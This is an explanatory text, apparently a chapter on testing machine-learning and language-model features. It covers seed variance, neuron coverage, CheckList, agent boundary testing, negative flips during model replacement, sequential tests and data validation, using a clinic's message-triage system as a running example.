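The researchers then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's standard score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures. But the average drop of 56 points was far larger than the differences between copies, so testing any one copy on pixelated pictures would have revealed the main problem.

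In an experiment with BERT, an early language model, researchers trained 100 versions to rate how similar two sentences are, and all of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the usual test. The researchers also checked whether each version rated sentences about a job as closer to "a woman is walking" or "a man is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the share of workers in each job who are women ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Some versions therefore relied on gender stereotypes about jobs much more than others, and the test scores gave little indication of which ones did.

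Later studies of language models have also found differences between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine new copies at each of five sizes and found that some training runs were outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that copies of larger models grew more alike late in training, while copies of smaller ones never did. Copies also came to agree faster and more reliably on common words than on rare ones. Edge cases often contain rare words, so one would expect two equally good models to differ on them, although the largest PolyPythias models are tiny by current standards.

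### Neuron coverage

Code coverage at least tells a programmer which lines no test has run. Researchers looked for a similar measure inside neural networks, which consist of many small units, called neurons, that each compute a number from the outputs of others. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

```
NC(T, t) = |{ n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T }| / |N|
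```

Here N is the set of neurons, T is the set of test inputs, and `out(n, x)` is the output of neuron n on input x, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

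*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, a measure of how many of a model's neurons a set of test inputs activates. It also introduced a tool that alters inputs to activate more neurons and to make several similar models disagree. The disagreement serves as the oracle, the means of detecting a wrong output. The tool's inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial inputs, which have small changes designed to fool a model. Retraining on the new inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

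But the tool was searching for high coverage, so the fact that it reached high coverage is not evidence that coverage reveals faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that such experiments more likely found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs than because of the coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by adding a term to two standard attack methods that pushed them to activate more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight image models and calculated how coverage correlated with three desirable properties, in 64 comparisons for each:

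| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more faults | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains realistic inputs | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a balanced mix of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The "faults" here were successful attacks, so coverage might still help find more ordinary failures. The researchers warned against maximising coverage but did not call it useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated another critical study and again found that searches guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than searches guided by gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the output.

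Defenders of neuron coverage replied that the older measures were badly designed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) set out eight requirements for a coverage measure, such as using a neuron's exact output instead of a threshold and accounting for how neurons vary together. It proposed a measure called NLC, which meets all eight and is based on the variance of the outputs.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, found a basic flaw in NLC, which is that adding tests can lower coverage. Suppose a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, and coverage falls with it. NLC's defenders avoid this by counting a test only if it raises the total, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues'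 experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

The critics accept that NLC could still guide a program that generates tests. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes the use of such measures on language models as largely unexplored. A clinic that rents its model over the internet can't use them because it can't see the model's neurons.

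### CheckList

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, needs only a model's inputs and outputs. A tester draws up a grid with language abilities down the side and kinds of test along the top. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains the kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, an invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test makes one that should affect it in a particular way. The last two are metamorphic relations. Part of a grid for the clinic might look like this:

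| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I have no chest pain, just checking in" is routine | Change "I have no" to "I haven't got any" | Delete "no": the label should become urgent |
| Time | "I had a stroke in 2009" is routine | Change 2009 to 2011 | Change "in 2009" to "just now": the label should become urgent |
| Spelling | "cant breath" is urgent | Add typing errors | |

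The tool that comes with CheckList generates many inputs quickly. For example, the template "My [relative] had a [illness] in [year]" produces 1,600 messages from eight relatives, ten illnesses and 20 years. These messages all test much the same ability, so the grid matters more than the number of messages, because an empty row shows the tester something nobody has tried.

The researchers found critical failures in both commercial and leading research models. In one user study, a team with a commercial sentiment analysis product (which judges whether a text is positive or negative) had already tested its model extensively but found new, actionable bugs. In another, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. They therefore found about 50% more bugs per test, which suggests that the grid also led them to write better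 tests.

The models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested mostly did a single task. Many teams now prompt a general language model instead, so the failures found in the older models don't indicate how current products will fail. The grid works just as well on the new models.

### Humanity's First Exam

Newer models still fail on some simple inputs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The set consists of 136 original questions and three close variants of each, with changes such as renaming the people or rearranging the picture.

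Each model answered every question six times. On a single attempt, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5, further down the ranking, fell from 91% to 63%.

Much of this drop comes from how the score is calculated. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, the chance that four attempts drawn at random from those six are all correct is one in three. One wrong answer out of 24 therefore cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%. Errors do compound this way in a feature that people use thousands of times a day, but the stricter score mostly magnifies the ordinary error rate.

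The more useful finding for testers is that a model's result on one question does little to predict its results on the others in the same family. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the strict measure, close to the 77.4% expected if its results within a family were completely independent. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions, so a team that tries only one phrasing could easily miss the one that fails. Repeating the same question would not be enough either, since only about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The rest came from questions it got wrong all six times.

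About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. Changing one detail of a well-known question is therefore an easy way to look for edge cases.

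The description "easy for people" needs qualification, because individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models did on one attempt. They had no calculators or other tools, and the reviewer attributed all their mistakes to slips. If such slips were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people's consistency, so the results don't show that people are more reliable than these models.

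The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model in a small panel had failed, so the scores don't estimate failure rates in everyday use. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions, so inputs that cause failures in one generation of models can still do so in the next.

### Automated search at an agent's boundaries

Writing such questions takes time, and several research groups have tried to automate the search for edge cases. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents, which have to follow a company's policy. Each condition in the policy forms a boundary between requests that the agent must treat differently. For example, a banking agent may change an account only after the customer gives two of four identity details, so the boundary lies between giving one detail and giving two.

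The method doesn't need the written policy. A language model posing as a customer holds 24 conversations with the agent, and a model then extracts rules from the agent's replies, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class". It writes a test for each rule, and writes more tests by combining a rule with one of 91 instructions, such as leaving out a required input. In the retail domain, 126 rules and 91 instructions gave 11,466 combinations, but one run could try at most 400. A selection program therefore favours rules unlike those it has already used and instructions that have produced usable tests.

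To measure how well the tests find faults, the researchers changed one policy passage at a time in an airline agent and a retail agent, making eight faulty versions of each. They compared AdaT² with an earlier tool, AgentEval, and with simply asking a model to write boundary tests from the same conversations:

| Agent | Method | Tests written | Planted faults found, of 8 | Tests per fault found |
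|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | AdaT² | 300 | 8 | 38 |
| Airline | AgentEval | 90 | 5 | 18 |
| Airline | Simple request | 126 | 6 | 21 |
| Retail | AdaT² | 276 | 4 | 69 |
| Retail | AgentEval | 83 | 2 | 42 |
| Retail | Simple request | 83 | 1 | 83 |

AdaT² found the most faults but needed about twice as many tests per fault as AgentEval. The pattern was similar for real faults in the unmodified agents. Across four domains, a human expert confirmed 12 faults from AdaT²'s 1,176 tests (one per 98 tests) and six from AgentEval's 350 (one per 58). This comparison somewhat overstates AgentEval's efficiency, because the first faults are usually the easiest to find and AgentEval runs out of tests early. A team with a small budget could reasonably start by simply asking a model for test cases and use a more elaborate search only if it needs more.

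The adaptive part of AdaT², which learns from earlier attempts, also seems to reduce the number of attempts only slightly. For the airline agent, AdaT² needed 52 attempts to produce 50 tests, while random selection needed about 75. But a fixed ranking without this learning needed about 55, so most of the reduction came from the ranking that the researchers had set in advance. Learning may have improved the tests themselves, since fewer of the airline tests produced with the fixed ranking were valid.

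Many of the tests AdaT² generated were wrong. A model judged that between 63% and 83% of them, depending on the domain, were valid and checked for behaviour that the agent's instructions, tools or documents defined. These judgements cost about two cents a test and agreed with a human expert's on 85% of a sample.

AdaT² also infers correct behaviour from what the agent says, so if the agent always misstates a rule, the tests may treat the misstatement as correct. This makes the method better suited to regression tests than to a first check of whether the agent follows the policy. Fewer than a quarter of the boundaries it covered had tests on both sides, and testing only one side can miss failures. For example, an agent that refused every request to change an account would pass any test in which the customer gives only one identity detail.

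### Finding weak slices

A single failure may be a fluke, or it may belong to a slice, a group of similar inputs that the feature handles badly. If the team already suspects a slice, it can score that slice separately. D'Amour and colleagues did this with ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, and found that accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than it did overall.

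A program can look for a slice that nobody suspects. A common approach converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that inputs with similar meanings have similar numbers. The program groups inputs with similar embeddings and reports the groups with the most failures, and a person reads the inputs in each reported group to work out what they have in common. For the clinic, one group might turn out to be messages that quote a reading from a device.

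Such a search will also report groups whose high failure rates are due to chance. Suppose the clinic's feature fails on 5% of messages, with no weak slices, and the program forms 100 groups of 20 messages. On average, between one and two groups will have a failure rate of 20% or more. The clinic should therefore collect new messages of the suspected kind and score those before it changes anything.

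D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the variation in accuracy by randomly shuffling the skin-type labels many times and measuring how much accuracy varied in the shuffled groups. Chance could explain the variation for most skin types, but for type IV, only 3% of shuffles produced variation as large as the real variation. Because they had examined several skin types, the type IV result could still be due to chance and needs follow-up. They called it exploratory.

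Kelly and colleagues had a language model label the cause of each failure. Partly hidden or overlapping objects played a role in 16% of the failed cases, and a second model gave the same main cause as the first 84% of the time. These labels quickly give a team a list of possible causes. To learn how often the tested model fails on overlapping objects, someone would also have to label which of the pictures it got right contain them.

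### Generated cases and real ones

Generated cases are easy to produce, contain no private information and can cover situations that haven't yet come up in use. But they may differ from what users send, as the scripted messages in Basu and colleagues' study did.

Simulated users can also be too consistent. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with human survey respondents. When the researchers reworded a question, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, one model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. A simulated patient may therefore never write "no allergies" and then mention a reaction to penicillin two lines later, as a real patient might.

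Asking a model for more cases doesn't necessarily produce different ones. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had models write ten programs from each of a set of underspecified, or vague, task descriptions. On one set of short programming exercises, all ten programs behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, because the models repeated one interpretation of the description. A model that writes test messages may also repeat one interpretation of its instructions.

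A harder problem is that the model that writes the tests may have the same blind spots as the model under test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, different companies' models often failed on the same question within a family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that errors in everyday reasoning were very consistent across language models. Using another company's model to write the tests may help, but these results suggest that it won't remove the problem. People in the second study made similar mistakes, so human testers can have these blind spots too.

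Real failures avoid these problems, because a user has already sent the input and the feature got it wrong. But they arrive slowly, and the first one may harm somebody. Kelly and colleagues combined the two sources. They began with simple AI mistakes that people had posted on social media, used these to work out which abilities to test, and then wrote new questions and variants. The clinic could do the same with the message about the glucose meter. A model could write 50 variants in which the meter shows LO, the patient is a child or the reading is from yesterday, and a nurse would decide which are urgent.

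## Experiments on replacing one model with another

A failure that a team has fixed can return when the team replaces the model, and the new model may also fail on inputs that worked before. These failures are easy to miss because new models usually score better on average.

### Negative flips behind a better score

Suppose an old model gets 9,000 of 10,000 items right and its replacement gets 9,200. The new model may have corrected 200 mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have corrected all 1,000 of the old model's mistakes and made 800 new ones. The same two-point gain is compatible with any number of negative flips, or right answers lost, from 0 to 800. Positive flips go from wrong to right. Suppose there are 300 negative flips and 500 positive ones:

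| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **9,200** | **800** | **10,000** |

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a gain. As in any comparison on shared items, only the 800 that flipped count. If the models were equally good, each flip would be as likely to be positive as negative. With b negative and c positive flips, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as:

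```
χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)
   = (|300 − 500| − 1)² / 800
   ≈ 49.5
```

Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so the new model is almost certainly better on average. With fewer than 25 flips, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact version of the test that treats each flip as a coin toss. If the clinic tests 300 messages and finds 4 negative and 10 positive flips, it can't yet conclude that the new model is better. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

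The test also assumes that the items are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) compares 500 pairs of runs from only 100 tasks, so it also reports how many tasks improved and how many got worse.

Even a convincing result describes only the average change. With 800 negative and 1,000 positive flips, χ² would be 22, still far more than chance would explain, but the new model would fail on nearly a tenth of the cases the old one got right.

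Papers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Some divide by all the items, which gives 3% in the example, and others divide by the items that the old model got right, which gives 3.3%. The choice matters much more when the old model is poor. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports an update that raised a model's score on a 5,000-problem mathematics test by 1.8 points. The new version failed on 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved, so the negative flip rate is about 5% by the first method and 55% by the second.

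### Flips in image classifiers and early language models

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were right on 78.3% of pictures, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of pictures without improving accuracy. Even replacing a very old classifier with a far more accurate one caused negative flips on about 3%. This is another effect of underspecification, because nothing in ordinary training makes a new model err on the same items as the old one.

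*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. When one version of BERT was replaced with another version or a related model, the negative flip rates on four tasks ranged from 2.0% to 10.7% of all items. In a comparison on seven tasks, changing only the random seed produced rates from about 2% to 11%. Rates were often higher when the new model had a different design or had learned from text in a different way. In one update on the paired questions, accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points: the new model corrected 3.17% of the items but got 2.82% wrong that the old model had answered correctly.

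The flips also tended to come in groups. When Xie and colleagues tried CheckList templates, a model usually passed or failed nearly every case of a given kind. On one set of sentences that switched between active and passive voice, the old model was right 99.9% of the time, but 90% of the cases were negative flips with its larger replacement. The researchers suspect that models trained with different seeds rely on different patterns in the data. If so, one lost message at the clinic may mean that the new model mishandles many others like it.

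### Training a new model to flip less

Both teams tried ensembles and distillation. An ensemble combines several separately trained models by averaging their outputs or taking a vote, which evens out their individual quirks. Distillation trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs as well as to give right answers. Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to items that the old model got right:

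```
loss = error on the true labels
     + (1 + 5 × old_right) × distance(new output, old output)

old_right = 1 if the old model was right on this item, otherwise 0
```

Training the new model to imitate the old one only on pictures the old model got right worked poorly. It left negative flips on 5.25% of pictures, compared with 3.90% for imitating the old model equally on all pictures and 2.35% for the combination above.

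| Update | Ordinary training | Distillation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image model, retrained (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44% | 2.35% | 1.70% |
| Larger image model (Yan and colleagues) | 4.89% | 2.90% | 1.64% |
| BERT, retrained (Xie and colleagues) | 4.31% | 2.99% | 1.90% |
| Larger BERT (Xie and colleagues) | 4.57% | 2.91% | 3.63% |

*Negative flips as a share of all items. The BERT figures are averages over seven tasks.*

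Ensembles take a lot of computation to run. Yan and colleagues combined 16 models, so classifying a picture took roughly 16 times as much computation as it would with one. Their old model was an ensemble too, so a team with a single old model may not get the same result. Xie and colleagues started from a single old model and used a vote among five new ones. The vote worked well for retraining but less well for moving to a larger BERT.

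A distilled model takes no more computing power to run than an ordinary one, but imitation can make it less accurate. In the update to a larger image model, for every 10,000 pictures, distillation prevented 199 negative flips but corrected 246 fewer of the old model's mistakes, so the distilled model made 47 more errors in total. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, however, the distilled models were slightly more accurate on average than the ordinary ones.

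Xie and colleagues also found an alternative to an ensemble that takes less compute to run. They trained 20 models and kept the one whose answers had the fewest flips relative to the other 19. On one task, when they retrained BERT, this typical model reduced negative flips from 4.3% to 2.8%, slightly lower than an ensemble's 3.1%. For the larger BERT, the typical model had 4.2% negative flips and an ensemble had 3.6%.

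A later method blends the two models' weights, the adjustable numbers inside them. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, continued training an old text classifier on its original data plus some new examples, and then averaged the result with the old model:

```
final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × retrained weights
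```

Raising α reduces flips but eventually loses the gain in accuracy. Negative flips fell from 3.3% with ordinary retraining to 1.4% on requests to a voice assistant, from 3.0% to 0.8% on bank customers' questions, and from 3.4% to 1.5% on news articles. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary retraining. Part of the improvement came from continuing to train the old model instead of starting from scratch.

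The blended model takes no more computation to run, and a team can change α without retraining, for example if users complain. But both models need the same design, and blending two that were trained separately can produce a bad model. Blending also made no difference on the news articles when the update added a new category. The training sets were small, with at most 1,500 examples.

Adding training data doesn't reliably reduce negative flips either. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, trained image classifiers in rounds, adding more pictures each time. Accuracy rose throughout, but negative flips between rounds fell on a dataset with ten kinds of picture and rose on one with 100. In another experiment, flips fell when every kind was equally common and rose when some were scarce in the training data. Part of the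 rise may be because a model that starts out mostly wrong has few right answers to lose. Still, a clinic that trains its own classifier will have few urgent examples, so it should check whether the new model misses emergencies the old one caught, even when it has only added data.

### Looking for a warning sign

A clinic that rents its model can't distil it or blend its weights, but if it could tell which questions an updated model was likely to get wrong, it could send those messages to a nurse or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for such a warning sign in six updates of the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, which anyone can download. The models had 7 to 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In the five main updates, the new version answered incorrectly between 2.6% and 55.2% of the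 items that the old one had got right.

One possible signal of a flip is the new model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Other signals compare the two versions, such as how much more probability the new model gives an answer than the old model does. Sheng and Lu fitted a simple predictor to confidence alone, then added one other signal at a time and checked whether the predictor ranked flips better on held-out items. They scored the ranking by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

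Other signals rarely did better than confidence on multiple-choice questions, where confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the larger of two test sets. On the harder mathematics test, comparing how the two versions rated an answer helped in three of the five main updates. Such comparisons also helped most often with programming, although one programming test had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, too few to support firm conclusions. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely helped.

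These signals would be harder to use in a product, because the scores cover only items that the old model got right, and the people running a live service don't know which those are. On all the multiple-choice questions in the larger set, the AUC for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not much better than guessing.

In three trials, Sheng and Lu used a comparison signal to send the riskiest 10% of items back to the old model. This repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips but lost some of the new model's improvements. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. They picked the signals after seeing the results, so the method might do worse on a new update. Many of the signals also require access to a model's internals, which companies that rent out models usually don't provide. For now, running both models on the same test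 items and comparing the results is much more dependable.

### Regression testing with a rented model

The clinic should ask its provider for a fixed version of the model, so that the model changes only when the clinic decides. The servers that run it can still change, as Anthropic's 2025 faults showed. Providers also retire versions within 12 to 18 months of release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five replacements of retired models happened after the model had stopped responding. Some teams keep an old model running beside the new one, but this only postpones the change.

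*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) points out that the old model provides a benchmark for acceptable quality, which makes replacing a model easier to test in one respect than launching a feature. With only two possible labels, models that agree on a message are either both right or both wrong, so the message can't be a flip. The clinic can therefore run both models on 10,000 old messages and have a nurse label only the disagreements, without seeing which model gave which label. With the numbers above, the nurse reads 800 messages instead of 10,000, which at 30 seconds each takes under seven hours instead of 83. This finds every flip in the sample, but none of the emergencies that both models miss.

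Some flips will be random, because an unchanged model can also give different answers to the same problem. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed engineering problems in one run and 8 in the next. The totals differed by only one, but the model's verdict changed on seven problems, with four correct rejections lost and three gained. This was the least consistent of eight such retests.

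Suppose two identical models each label an urgent message correctly 90% of the time. If each model runs once, the message will look like a negative flip 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time. The clinic should run each version several times on the messages that matter most. It should also compare the old model with itself to learn how many flips to expect when nothing has changed.

A team that replaces a model also has to recheck its prompts, and many products use several for one request. *AI Assurance* warns that a new model may follow some instructions more strictly than the old one or read an ambiguous phrase differently. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a routine from Tursio, a company whose first change of model took a couple of months. The team runs a set of tests on the new model, revises the prompts for the tasks that fail and repeats this until every test passes. It then runs regression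 tests on the rest of its workload. Tursio reports that this cut the time to a couple of weeks. Since the team edits its prompts to pass the first set of tests, it needs fresh examples for the final comparison.

### Tests that stop early

These runs cost money, especially for agents. A sequential test avoids some runs by checking the evidence after each result and stopping once it is strong enough. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that early stopping needs a rule designed for it. A team can't repeat an ordinary significance test after every run, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

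AgentAssay, the testing tool that Bhardwaj built, uses a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose a good version of an agent passes 90% of runs and an unacceptable one passes 80%. After each run, the tool adds a number to a running total, depending on which of those two rates makes the result more likely:

```
pass:   add ln(0.80 / 0.90) ≈ −0.12
fail:   add ln(0.20 / 0.10) ≈ +0.69

accept the version when the total falls to −2.25
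reject the version when the total rises to +2.89
```

These limits give about a 5% chance of rejecting a good version and a 10% chance of accepting an unacceptable one. Twenty passes in a row are enough to accept, and five failures in a row are enough to reject. If the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs, roughly half of what a fixed-size test needs. (The paper gives 34 runs for the 80% case, but its formula doesn't produce that figure.) If the true rate is about 85%, the average is closer to 80 runs, because the evidence from passes and failures nearly cancels out.

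The 78% saving in Bhardwaj's experiments is unusually large because every run passed, so the test always stopped after 22 straight passes instead of 100 runs. No version had a lower pass rate than another, so the experiments can't show how often the method would catch a real decline.

Bhardwaj also reports a 100% saving from analysing recorded runs, but accepts that comparing them with a new version requires new runs. Another method in the paper compares "fingerprints" of an agent's behaviour, such as its steps and the length of its output, and detected changes 86% of the time. Such changes may be harmless, and none made an agent fail in these experiments.

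Sequential tests have other limits. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point can vary between runs, and that the team must still decide how large a decline it will accept. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) says that the model must behave consistently throughout the test and the items must come from a well-defined population. If the easy items come first, the test may accept a version before it reaches the hard ones, so a team should shuffle the items first.

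Rare cases are the larger problem for the clinic. If one message in a hundred is urgent, a random sample of 54 will probably contain none. The clinic could use a sequential test for overall accuracy, but it should always run its whole set of urgent messages.

### A release rule for the clinic's inbox

The clinic needs separate limits for the two kinds of error, because a routine message marked urgent wastes a minute of a nurse's time, while an emergency marked routine may lead to a death. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 randomly chosen recent messages and another 300 that clinicians have confirmed as urgent, and that it used none of them to adjust the prompt. It runs both models once on each random message and five times on each urgent one.

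An urgent message counts as caught if a model labels it urgent in at least four of the five runs. It counts as lost if the old model caught it and the new one labels it urgent in two runs or fewer. For two identical models that each get a message right 90% of the time, this happens by chance less than 1% of the time, instead of 9% with single runs. The clinic could then use this rule:

```
release the new model only if:

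1. on the random messages, the 95% confidence interval for
   the change in accuracy lies entirely above −0.5 points

2. on the 300 urgent messages, the new model catches at least
   as many as the old one and loses no more than 3

3. a nurse and a developer have read every lost message, and
   the nurse has agreed that the clinic can accept each loss
```

With 300 negative and 500 positive flips, accuracy on the random messages rises by two percentage points, with an interval of about 1.4 to 2.6, so the new model meets the first condition. That condition also rules out a model that catches every emergency by marking every message urgent.

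The limits of 0.5 points and three messages are judgements, and another clinic might choose different ones. Losing three of 300 urgent messages is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 2.6%, so a clinic that wants a firmer guarantee needs to test more than 300.

The review matters because the cap counts all losses equally. If all three lost messages quote a reading from a device, the new model probably mishandles that whole kind of message, and the clinic should write more of them and test again. A single loss can justify stopping the release if the new model also misses every variant of that message. The nurse should also look at any message that fell from five correct runs to three, because the cap doesn't count it but the new model may still miss it in use. The nurse makes the final decision because a developer eager to release can easily explain away three messages.

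### Why some negative flips are acceptable

A stricter clinic might refuse any new model that misses an emergency the old one caught. Suppose the old model catches 270 of 300 urgent messages and the new one catches 282, missing 3 that the old one caught but catching 15 that the old one missed. At those rates, the old model misses 100 of every 1,000 emergencies and the new one misses 60. Refusing the new model would protect 10 of those 1,000 patients but leave 50 others with missed emergencies.

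A ban on flips is also nearly impossible to satisfy. Yan and colleagues point out that copying the old model gives a negative flip rate of zero but keeps all its mistakes. Xie and colleagues first required zero flips in training, then allowed up to a maximum rate because they could not ensure that training would meet the stricter requirement. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the same kind of limit for models that learn to decline unanswerable questions.

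Still, there are good reasons to count a negative flip as worse than an ordinary error. Schumann and colleagues note that people notice immediately when a familiar request stops working, but take longer to notice a better average. At the clinic, nurses may have learned which messages the old model handles well and stopped double-checking them, so a new failure on those messages is more likely to go uncorrected. The cap of three gives such losses extra weight without letting one outweigh any number of gains.

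Until the provider withdraws the old model, the clinic can avoid most of this trade-off by running both models and alerting the nurse if either outputs "urgent". This keeps every alert that the old model would have raised but causes more false alarms.

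## Checks on live data and live users

The clinic's release rule relies on messages that patients have already sent. After release, the messages may change, a supplier may alter the format of a record, and people may react to the feature in ways that no one could learn from stored messages. Teams therefore also check the data that reaches a live model and release new versions to users in stages.

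### Data tests before the model runs

A data test checks incoming data before the model uses it. Suppose each message reaches the clinic's harness with the patient's age and language. The clinic could check every message as it arrives, and each day's messages together:

```
for each message:
    require text is not empty
    require age is missing, or a whole number from 0 to 120

for each day's messages:
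    require share with missing age < 5%
    require change in every language's share < 5 points
```

The checks on single messages cover types and ranges. The limit on missing ages would catch a web form that had stopped sending ages. The last check compares live messages with the clinic's test messages. If 8% of the test messages were in Spanish and 17% of today's are, nobody has tested the feature on today's mix of messages. A team that trains its own model makes the same comparison with its training data.

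*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) made Google's case for such tests, arguing that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain in a model's speed or accuracy, and that researchers had paid much less attention to data than to algorithms. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ can now infer rules from a sample of data, which saves a lot of work on tables with hundreds of columns. But these tools examine only the data, not the program that will use it.

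*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented travel company. One night a completed booking arrives without an email address. The data test allows it, and the program that emails discounts to customers crashes. The next night the test rejects a batch because it contains the location "GER" and a rare guest category, both of which the company's programs can handle. The engineers let the batch through, and a different program crashes because it divides by the spread of the revenue figures, which happens to be zero.

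PrismaDV uses a language model to read a program's code and write tests for what the program assumes about its data. Its developers tried it on 60 programs, each with 25 batches of data in which they had put errors. Of the 1,500 cases, 673 were harmful and 827 were harmless, because an error could break one program but not another.

| Tool | False alarms (of 827 harmless cases) | Missed (of 673 harmful cases) |
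|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 (84%) | 113 (17%) |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 (57%) | 217 (32%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 (14%) | 305 (45%) |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 (33%) | 140 (21%) |

Reading the code clearly helped reduce false alarms. The GPT-5 version ranks first in the paper, with an F1 score of 77% against Deequ's 24%. F1 combines the share of a tool's calls that are right with the share of the real cases it finds, but the calculation here seems to treat the harmless batches as the cases to find. If the harmful batches are the cases to find, the same counts give 64% for the GPT-5 version, 72% for the Gemini version and 58% for Deequ. PrismaDV still scores higher than Deequ, but by much less, and the GPT-5 version no longer ranks first.

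These rates don't predict how often the tools would raise an alarm on an ordinary day, because every batch in the experiment contained a planted error. Another limitation is that language models wrote the 60 programs. Still, the best-known tools flagged most of the harmless errors and missed between a sixth and a third of the harmful ones.

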